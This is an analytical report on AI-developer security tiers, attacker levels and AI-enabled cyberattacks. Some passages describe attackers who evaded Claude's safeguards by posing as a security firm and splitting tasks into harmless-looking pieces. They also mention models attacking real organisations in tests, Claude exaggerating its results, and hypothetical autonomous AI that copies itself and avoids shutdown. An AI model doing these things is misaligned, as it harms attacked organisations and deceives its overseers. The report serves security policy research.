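A long list of assumptions also limits how confident anyone should be in a rating. If a rating depends on five independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is 77%. Testing the system more thoroughly won't raise that figure unless the tests check the assumptions. A developer could easily have stronger evidence for an OC3 rating based on dozens of realistic test attacks than for an OC5 rating based mainly on an argument about the system's design.

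The most dangerous attacks may be ones that nobody thought to rule out. The American embassy in Moscow could have reviewed its encryption in 1980 and found nothing wrong, because the bugged typewriters of Project GUNMAN picked up the text as people typed it. Stating assumptions can help with this problem, though it doesn't fully solve it. If the reviewers had written down their assumption that the typewriters were exactly as IBM had built them, someone might have opened one to check.

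## Which tier should an AI developer defend against, and who decides?

AI developers mostly choose for themselves which tier their defences are tested against. Since a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many have published safety policies that state which dangerous abilities they will look for in their models and what precautions they will take if they find them. Most of these policies mention possible attackers, though often in only a few words.

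Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of 21 April 2026. Several policies use labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attackers at all. Amazon gives an example of a "moderately skilled" attacker, someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Magic, an AI start-up, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing power. Even this student is hard to place on RAND's scale, because the budget fits an OC3 crime syndicate but working alone fits an OC1 amateur.

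A test's result can change when terms are left undefined. Suppose a model completes a difficult step of an attack on 3% of its attempts. If the testers give it five independent attempts, it has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, and with 100 attempts the chance is 95%. Zhang asks which number of attempts better reflects the time and money an attacker has, and the label "well-resourced" is too vague to answer that.

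### Misusers and thieves

The attackers in Zhang's survey are people who might misuse a model to build a weapon or hack someone, and they aren't necessarily the people who might steal the model. A novice can ask a chatbot for help with a virus without breaking into anything, but a thief has to get past the developer's security.

The people a model would help most are often the least able to steal it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, reports that its members' policies on cyberattacks focus on the help models could give low-skilled attackers. The policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups. The Forum notes that such groups may get less immediate value from AI tools but could do the greatest harm.

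The passages Zhang quotes from OpenAI and Meta are about misuse. OpenAI's April 2025 policy defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and also mentions terrorists and professional hackers. Meta's April 2026 policy describes actors ranging from small cells with low or moderate skill to "a group with extensive resources". A reader can't tell from these descriptions which thieves either company's security should stop.

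Google DeepMind connects misuse with theft in its September 2025 policy. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources, and are probably less capable of stealing the model than RAND's OC3 groups. If that is right, a model whose main danger is helping such people needs less protection than SL3. The policy mentions "well-resourced state actors" in connection with cyberattacks, so the company evidently expects the relevant attackers to vary with the danger.

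### Which attackers did Anthropic leave out?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the most detailed published list of potential thieves, sorted into those its "ASL-3 Security Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) should stop and those it need not. The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected it to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

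Anthropic published version 2.1, which covered more insiders than version 2.2, six weeks earlier. The table compares the two. The last column gives the closest RAND level, an approximate match that Anthropic did not make.

| Attacker | March 2025 (v2.1) | May 2025 (v2.2) | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies | Covered | Covered | Up to OC3 |
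| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Covered | Covered | OC2 |
| Employees with no access to systems that process model weights | Covered | Covered | Below a typical OC3 insider |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Covered, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Left out | OC3 insider |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to build new attacks from zero-days | Left out | Left out | About OC4 |
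| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | Left out | Left out | OC4 and OC5 |

Much like RAND, Anthropic judged state attackers by the operation they were running. It committed to stopping a state's routine scan of thousands of companies, but not a state's campaign against Anthropic itself. It reasoned that further tests should confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm.

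The change to insiders appears in a footnote, and Anthropic (2026) lists it as a minor revision. But the footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider purely by access, so even a brilliant hacker is a "basic" insider unless their job includes handling the weights, and a mediocre one with that access is sophisticated. RAND's OC3 insider is an employee with significant access to sensitive resources. Version 2.2 therefore covers the crime syndicates in OC3 but leaves out many of the insiders in the same tier.

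Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why in its log of past changes. For weapons, Anthropic worried about many people getting an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its restrictions) than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the model therefore made little difference to the risk. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic worried mainly about the AI sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

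### What did critics object to?

Part of the criticism was about timing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced later the same month that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under the standard. Critics suspected that Anthropic had relaxed a requirement it was about to miss. Nobody outside the company could check this, and there are innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic had met the old requirement with temporary measures that cost too much to keep. Anthropic also described the protections as a precaution, since its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard before it was sure a model needed it.

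A more lasting objection is that insiders and outsiders are hard to separate. If an employee with access could steal the weights, a gang that has stolen that employee's login probably could too, and Anthropic still promised to stop the gang. Critics also pointed out that the public didn't know how many employees had the relevant access. The exemption was small if only a dozen did, but the standard was much weaker if most of the technical staff did.

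It was also unclear who counted as an insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the standard's promise to stop corporate spies. Large AI developers run models on rented machines, and some of the cloud company's staff may have lasting access to them. The essay takes "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic, so staff at Amazon or Google would be outsiders whom Anthropic had promised to stop. On a broader reading, anyone with lasting access to the machines is a sophisticated insider, wherever they work, and the promise doesn't cover them. That reading clears Anthropic of breaking its policy, but it also means the promise to stop corporate spies excluded some of the best-placed ones, which few readers would have guessed.

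Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reason that a developer should defend against the people who would do more harm with a stolen model. This can leave out a thief who has no use for a bioweapon but from whom the model could reach someone who does. For example, a foreign company might steal the model to avoid the cost of training its own, and store it badly. A criminal gang could then steal it from that company, and someone could post it online, where any novice could download it without the skill to steal it. This route may be unlikely, but it becomes more likely as models become more valuable.

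The case for leaving insiders and states out of the required defenses is weakest for models that can do AI research. Version 2.2 required only the ASL-3 standard for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It required protection against states once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. A rival state could gain a great deal by stealing a model between those two thresholds and running thousands of copies, but version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to prepare for that.

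### From a promise to a recommendation

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Earlier versions committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification for the rewrite was a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers may take the lead if one developer pauses to improve its security and the others carry on. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

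The attackers in the industry-wide recommendations are stronger than those in the 2025 standard. Anthropic set them out in July 2026 as follows:

| What the model can do | Whom security should stop, as a recommendation for the industry | What Anthropic itself plans |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Opportunistic thieves | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
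| Replace the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups; roughly RAND's SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Any team, including one backed by a leading state; roughly SL4. Also insiders with the highest access | Research into much stronger security, and detailed logs of all critical AI development |

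Anthropic has almost reversed its treatment of insiders. In 2025 it left employees who could reach the model weights out of the threats it aimed to defend against. For the most capable models, it now recommends controls on everyone up to and including the chief executive. This makes sense if such a model could give enormous power to whoever controls it, because the person in charge may be the one best placed to misuse it.

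Anthropic's recommendation on states has a gap. It wants developers to argue convincingly that stolen weights would not make even teams backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. RAND designed SL4 against the ordinary operations of leading states, and SL5 against the few they prioritize most. Stealing a model that could replace a rival's entire research staff seems likely to be one of those few. Under SL4, a state willing to spend $1 billion would probably still have a fair chance of succeeding.

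Anthropic also lets the tier depend on politics, since a developer would need to prepare for the strongest plausible attackers that no credible safety regime restrains. If two countries joined such a regime and each trusted it, their developers could stop treating each other as potential thieves, and the required defence might fall by a level or more. This could encourage countries to negotiate, though a company would have to judge whether a foreign intelligence service was keeping to the agreement.

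Anthropic makes firmer promises in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all competitors with a model of the third kind, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which the race is close and another developer is careless.

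The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The defence is that a promise no company can keep alone isn't worth much. People who relied on the old policy also had some notice, though only in a footnote to version 2.2, that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

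Anthropic can still slow down when it wants to. In November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to improve safety and security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei and his colleagues will decide whether progress is satisfactory.

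### What do public rules require?

Public rules so far mostly require developers to state which attackers they defend against, and leave the choice to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that a developer can show it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Under the code's security goal, the developer must specify which threat actors it intends to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects given what its models can do.

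A signatory therefore can't ignore insiders. But the goal sets no minimum on RAND's scale, so one company could aim to stop a disgruntled engineer while another prepares for an agent planted by a foreign government. The goal covers states only if the company "expects" them to attack, which leaves much to the company's judgement.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also reward vagueness, because a developer that loses its weights to an OC4 operation could more easily deny a violation if it had promised "appropriate" security than if it had promised to stop such operations. The maximum fine is also small, at about 1.3% of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

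Companies' promises are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can say whether a defence that stops 95% of OC3 operations is good enough. The scores measure what companies have written, so a company with a low score may have good security, and one with a high score may not.

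### How do the military and nuclear regulators choose?

The US Department of Defense chooses which attacker to defend against as a formal step in designing weapons. *Chasing a Moving Cyber Target*, an article in the defence magazine SIGNAL, sets out the five steps of the department's cyber survivability procedure. The table applies these steps to two hypothetical AI models.

| Step | Model that answers customers' questions | Model that automates AI research |
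|---|---|---|
| 1. Select the type of mission | Routine business | Work that affects national security |
| 2. Select the tier of adversary | OC2 or OC3 | OC4 or OC5 |
| 3. Select how far the mission depends on computers | Partly; staff can take over | Completely |
| 4. Select the impact of compromise or loss | Lost revenue | Irreversible, since nobody can recall stolen weights |
| 5. Determine the risk category | Low | Highest |

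The military version ranks missions from accounting at the bottom to nuclear submarines at the top. Its adversary tiers name specific adversaries, with Russia's foreign intelligence service at the top, followed by Russia's military intelligence service and then China. "We can now say Russia; before, we had to wink," one of the department's analysts told SIGNAL. Naming adversaries helps designers study particular methods of attack, but it brings back the problem that the same agency can run both cheap and expensive operations.

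The supplier works through the steps, but the commander who will use the weapon makes the final decision on which weaknesses need fixing. AI developers have no equivalent of that commander. The people who would suffer if someone misused a stolen model are mostly not customers, and they have no say in the design. The department's analysts also worry when a supplier copies the official requirements word for word, because it suggests that nobody has thought about how they apply. A developer could copy RAND's list of measures with as little thought.

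Nuclear regulation goes further, because the government decides which attackers a company must defend against. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", the attack that a plant's operator must be able to defend against. It includes well-trained, armed attackers who may have help from an insider. The operator does not have to protect the plant against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, because that is the armed forces' job.

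Any exemption for AI developers should depend on how much the attacker put into the operation, rather than on who the attacker is. The nuclear rule exempts operators from defending against a kind of enemy, whereas RAND's levels describe operations, so the rule can't simply be copied by making developers responsible up to OC4 and the government responsible for OC5. If developers were exempt from defending against all attacks by foreign governments, they would have no duty to stop an intelligence officer who spends three weeks looking for unpatched software. Every developer whose weights were stolen would also have a reason to blame a state, even if the thief got in through a flaw that an update would have fixed.

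The armed forces can also see a military attack on a power station and respond to it. A state that steals model weights tries to go unnoticed, and the theft happens inside a private company's network, which a government can't guard from outside. To take responsibility for defending against OC5, the government would need people and equipment inside the company and some control over how the company builds its systems.

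### Who should answer for OC5?

The main argument for leaving OC5 to governments is that they are better able to defend against it. RAND doubted that any company could reach SL5 without help from the national security community. Governments know which methods foreign services use, can investigate job applicants more deeply than an employer can, and can threaten retaliation. A law that held a company fully liable for failing to stop a $1 billion operation would punish it for something it may have been unable to prevent. Such a law might also push development towards companies or countries with weaker rules.

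But the developer controls much of what makes such an operation possible. It decides how many people can reach the weights, whether the machines holding them are connected to the internet, and how soon to train a model that a state would spend years trying to steal. Governments can't easily add these protections afterwards. The developer also profits from the model, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. If it has no responsibility for the top tier, it has little reason to count that harm when deciding whether to train the model.

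The fact that a company cannot stop an OC5 attack is therefore a better argument against penalising it after a theft than against imposing duties beforehand. A developer could be required to report honestly that its defence would probably fail against OC5, build the parts of SL5 that it can, and give government specialists enough access to help with the rest. None of these duties requires it to defeat a foreign intelligence service by itself.

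Somebody would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The nuclear exemption is easier to defend because an operator needs a licence to run a plant. The regulator that grants it knows the plant could not withstand an enemy's army and accepts that risk on the public's behalf. An AI developer that leaves OC5 out of its security policy makes that decision for the public without asking. The developer may well be right that the benefits of its model outweigh the danger of theft, but it has a large financial interest in that conclusion, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

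## Does AI change what a tier means?

An AI agent, a model that can use software tools and carry out a long task by itself, lets an operation do more skilled work without adding people. RAND's levels still work up to a point, because they are based on what an operation could achieve.

The definitions list a team's people, money and equipment, but not the AI it may use. If the lone hacker who defines OC2 has today's AI agents, OC2 is a much more dangerous level than it was in 2024, and a defence that stopped OC2 attackers then may not stop them now. If that hacker works without AI, the meaning of OC2 is unchanged, but $10,000 may now buy an operation well above that level.

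### An OC3 operation on an OC2 budget

Suppose ten professionals would need six months to steal a company's source code. At 50 working weeks a year and 40 hours a week, that is 10,000 hours of work. Suppose also that one hacker with AI agents can do the same job in five weeks. The agents scan the network, write the attack code, try stolen passwords and sort the files, while the hacker chooses the target, checks results and makes the risky decisions. The hacker works 200 hours, and the agents do the work that would have taken people the other 9,800. Twelve agents working day and night at a human's pace could do that much in five weeks.

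If the agents cost 80 cents for every hour of human work they replace, they cost $7,840. Another $2,000 pays for servers.

| | Ten professionals | One hacker with agents | RAND's OC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | 6 months | 5 weeks | Several weeks |
| Human work | 10,000 hours | 200 hours | About 200 hours |
| Spending | Up to $1 million | $9,840 | Up to $10,000 |
| Result | Stolen source code | Stolen source code | Whatever one skilled hacker could achieve |

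The hacker fits OC2 on people, time and money, but the result is what RAND would expect from OC3, so the operation counts as OC3 under RAND's rule. A company that believes nobody would spend $1 million to rob it might settle for SL2 and lose its code to someone who spent less than $10,000.

The example works only because the agents do 98% of the job. If they did 90%, the hacker would have 1,000 hours of work left, or 25 weeks full-time. At 80%, it would be 50 weeks. An operation can be mostly automated and still need more human work than OC2 allows.

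Agents also don't make everything cheaper. If the professionals spent $600,000 of their $1 million on skilled work and $400,000 on a bribe, cutting the cost of the skilled work by 99% would still leave a total of $406,000, about 40 times the OC2 cap. The hacker can get an OC3 result cheaply only where nearly all the money goes to work done at a keyboard.

### Does AI help weak attackers more than strong ones?

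If AI helped attackers at every level equally, RAND's levels would stay the same relative to each other and only the figures would need changing. In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI tried to estimate the effect by modelling nine kinds of attack, from OC1 to OC5 (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*).

| Level | Attack | Estimated yearly damage with the AI of October 2025 |
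|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher, with the largest increase of the nine |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought logins | Higher |
| OC2 | Breaking in by phishing and malware that steals logins | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
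| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Small changes therefore compound. If AI raised each factor by 30%, the expected damage would nearly triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, which is also meant for other dangers, such as biological weapons.

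SaferAI estimated the factors using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. Estimators first saw a figure for attacks without AI, then judged how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task.

Nine of the 43 human experts SaferAI approached made these estimates, in two rounds with a discussion in between, but only for ransomware against small firms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, estimated the other eight attacks by playing five invented security experts. On the one attack that both groups estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans predicted a much larger rise in total damage than Claude did, in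 some cases more than ten times as large.

The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders strong attackers. Claude's invented experts argued that unreliable tools could slow down a skilled team, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The narrower ranges left out some of the rare, very expensive attacks, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

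Apart from the large increase for phishing, they found no clear link between an attacker's level and how much AI helped. The two ransomware models, both at OC3, moved in opposite directions. If that is even roughly right, a single AI adjustment for each level can't bring the levels up to date, because attacks within a level change by different amounts.

The models also keep each attacker at its original level. They estimate how much more damage an OC3 gang does with AI, but not whether AI turns an OC2 hacker into an OC3 attacker. Their comparison of small and large targets comes closest to addressing this. With AI, more ransomware gangs attacked small firms, but the number attacking large ones hardly rose.

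Both benchmark scores behind the October 2025 estimates are now out of date. SaferAI assumed that the best AI at the time could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It performed about as well as Anthropic's best model of February 2026 on short hacking tasks, and about as well as Anthropic's best model of November 2025 on longer ones. Attackers can therefore probably download a stronger model than the one SaferAI treated as the best at the time. SaferAI also estimated the damage from an AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. Those estimates were again significantly higher, and are probably now the better guide.

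### A spying campaign that was mostly automated

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The group told Claude that it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. The group's software then divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

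People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack.

The campaign is hard to place on RAND's scale. State sponsorship suggests OC4, but the group relied overwhelmingly on free, public hacking tools, and only a handful of its attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic calls the group well resourced but doesn't give its size or budget. If the 80–90% figure for AI's share of the work is accurate, people still did 10–20%, well above the 2% in the example of the lone hacker.

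The human operators spent much of their effort checking Claude's results, because Claude often exaggerated, reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the security firm Irregular, describes this checking as one of the remaining barriers to fully automatic attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported.

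*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The spying group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, which was more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts used, so a count of techniques would not have singled it out. It got the maximum risk score of 100 because of the software it had built to let Claude link the stages of an attack. Across all the accounts, the attackers' own technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in that score. The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers.

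A year later, more attackers were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist with stolen access keys, several criminals with suspected ties to one extortion group, and a state spy, all running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal operation copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what a typical attacker can do. But they do show that a skilled attack no longer implies a skilled team, which makes it harder to work out who was responsible for a break-in.

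### What if an attack needs computing power?

Agents can replace programmers, but some attacks also need a great deal of computing power. For example, an attacker can break RSA encryption by factoring a very large number into the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. Researchers test how hard this is on public challenge numbers. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* reports that in September 2026 Eric Lu announced the factoring of the 862-bit number RSA-260. Scientific American noted that Lu at first gave very few details of the method.

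In 2020 the record for factoring was an 829-bit number. Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* reports that the calculation took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) on tens of thousands of machines. By the usual formula for the method used then, an 862-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much computing, or roughly 7,000 core-years. At an assumed one cent per core-hour, that would cost about $600,000, or 60 times the OC2 cap.

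Suppose one engineer did such a job with AI agents that adapted the software and ran it. The project would fit OC2 by number of people but OC3 by computing power. If the engineer's employer already had the machines, though, they would barely appear in the project's budget, just as a state's existing stockpile of hacking tools would barely appear in the budget of an operation that used it.

The same distinction applies to the 1,024-bit keys that some old systems still use. In 2020 a reader of Schneier on Security thought breaking one would cost many millions of dollars. By the same formula, breaking such a key takes about 80 times as much computing as breaking RSA-260, so an amateur with a good agent and a laptop is still no threat to it.

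### Scales that rate the AI itself

AISI rates models instead of operations. It sorts short hacking tasks into four levels of difficulty and records how many a model can do. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. It also reports that 2025 was the first year a model completed an expert-level task, which calls for up to ten years' experience. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average in 2026.

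AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve a range imitating a small, weakly defended company. By December two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions.

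These results don't translate directly into OC levels. A model that solves Zero Energy can break into a fairly secure network without help, which is more than many professionals can do. But an operation may also need money, an employee to bribe or years of access to a supplier. An amateur and a state can also use the same model. The software around the model matters too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks models as attackers in a "Cyber Weapon Index", argues that it increasingly makes sense to rate the whole system, including its tools and how independently it works.

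A different proposal, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, does use RAND's ladder. It describes AI systems that could run long, multi-stage attacks entirely by themselves, at the level of today's top criminal or state-linked groups, and sets OC3 as the minimum level for such systems. They would also have to keep themselves going by obtaining computers and money, coordinating their copies and avoiding shutdown. Solving a cyber range is evidence that a system can hack, but little evidence that it can do these other things.

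They guessed that such systems might become feasible between 2028 and 2030, when AI could complete tasks that take a human expert a month. The later date assumed that the length of hacking tasks AI can do would double every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a newer estimate, from February 2026, of 4.7 months. With that figure, the later date becomes about spring 2028, and two models released since that estimate have exceeded even the faster trend.

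### Where does an AI with nobody behind it belong?

An AI might also attack without a principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests. Ee and colleagues suggest three ways operators could lose control of an attacking system: its aims may differ from theirs, an enemy may hijack it, or many agents may interact unexpectedly. If a system is hijacked, the hijacker becomes its principal, so the system's attacks should be rated at the level of the hijacker's whole operation.

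For the others, the most natural approach is to apply RAND's rule as usual. If the AI can do what ten experienced professionals could do in several months, its operation is OC3. Having no human in charge affects which goals the AI might pursue and whether anyone can deter it, but doesn't by itself make it more capable.

An AI attacker's level may be unusually unstable. RAND describes what a team has at the start of an operation, and a human team rarely grows much during one. Suppose an AI starts with ten copies of itself, each as good as one professional, and takes over enough computers to double that number every week. After four weeks it would have 160 copies, more than the hundred people in an OC4 team. It still wouldn't be a full OC4 attacker, because it would have no legal cover, no power to intercept communications and no trained spies. Its copies would also tend to make the same mistakes.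 It might be above OC3 in hacking but below it in getting someone into a building, unless it could pay or threaten a person to go in.

Some of RAND's feasibility scores wouldn't apply to an AI attacker, because they partly reflect what attackers are willing to risk. A criminal may avoid a kidnapping for fear of prison, but an AI can't go to prison, and nobody knows what would deter it. A company worried about such an attacker should probably list the AI's abilities individually rather than rely on the attacker's level alone.

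### Three ways to repair the ladder

The simplest repair is to update the prices regularly, which RAND could do in two ways. It could keep OC2's $10,000 and redefine the level as whatever one hacker can do for that money with current AI. Every old rating would then be out of date, because the attacker it refers to would have become stronger. Or RAND could keep the abilities fixed, so that OC3 remained what ten professionals could do in 2024, and publish what that costs now. Old ratings would keep their meaning, but more people could afford to attack. If each OC3 operation has an independent 1% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one theft.

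Prices would also need frequent updates. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold. A yearly price list could be badly wrong before the next one came out. The list would also need separate prices for different attacks, since cheaper software doesn't make bribes cheaper.

Another option is to drop people and dollars from the definitions and rate attackers only by what they can do. The Defense Science Board did this when it based its tiers on whether attackers use known flaws, find new ones or plant their own. A company can test its defences against a list of abilities without knowing how many people or agents an attacker has. But the tiers would become less useful for predicting who will attack. If cheap agents allow amateurs to find zero-days, those amateurs move up to the Board's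 Tier III, and a company can no longer assume that few attackers are that capable.

The third repair keeps the levels and adds a label for the attacker's AI, such as "none", "open-weight model", "commercial model with safeguards" or "leading model without safeguards". Zhang's profiles already score skill with AI models, and the risk score Guru and colleagues use includes how much the model contributed to the harm. A label like this would help a company consider what a gang it knows might do with a better model.

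The labels would go out of date quickly, however. AISI found that open-weight models trail the leaders in hacking by four to seven months, so the bottom of the scale would reach today's top within about half a year. Five levels and four labels also make 20 combinations, and a planner could easily count the AI twice, since RAND's level is already supposed to reflect everything behind an operation. Access to a model is also a poor guide to how well someone uses it. The spies of 2025 used a commercial product, and the software they built around it set them apart.

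Abilities are probably the best basis for the levels, because a defence has to stop what an attacker does, whatever it cost. A dated note beside each level could record what an attack costs and which AI that estimate assumes. The source-code theft would stay at OC3, with a note that one hacker using current agents can do it for under $10,000. When agents became cheaper, only the note would change. A company reading it would know to expect more OC3 attempts and could work out whether its present defence lets too many through.

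## How much defensive skill does a restricted AI keep?

If one hacker with cheap AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, defenders will probably want AI help too. How much protection they lose by using a deliberately restricted AI depends on how it is restricted and what job it is doing.

Suppose a company asks an AI to guard its file server. The AI reads the server's code and finds a flaw that lets visitors request files outside the shared folder. It writes a small attack to prove the flaw is real, then fixes the code. Afterwards it watches the logs, and when it sees an intruder using a stolen password, it blocks the connection and changes the password. These are five different tasks: finding flaws, proving them exploitable, patching, monitoring and responding.

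### Four kinds of restriction

A developer can leave certain attack techniques out of a model's training so that the model never learns them. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a filter that blocks them, in which case the model still has the skill but users can't easily reach it. The company using the model can limit its permissions and independence, for instance by letting it read logs but not change the firewall without a person's approval. The company can also choose a weaker model than the best available, perhaps because it can run the weaker one on its own machines.

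| Restriction | Finding flaws | Proving them exploitable | Patching | Monitoring | Responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack knowledge left out of training | Some loss | Largest loss | Little loss, except in testing the repair | May miss unfamiliar methods | Some loss in analysing malware |
| Refusals and filters | Blocks some requests | Probably blocks the most | Blocks some requests to tighten security | Little effect on reading logs | Can block help during an attack |
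| Limited permissions and independence | Little loss if the AI can read the code | Needs a copy that it may attack | Can write a patch but not install it | Blind where it has no access | Largest loss, since it may have to wait for a person |
| Weaker model | Misses more | Largest loss | Some loss on difficult flaws | Little loss on obvious signs | More errors of judgement |

Researchers have measured some of these effects. The others are only what one would expect from how each restriction works.

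### What did Moonshot's cuts cost?

The clearest measurement comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both from the released version but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

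It then tested the model with and without the cuts on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
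|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is therefore still strong at attacking, and anyone can download it.

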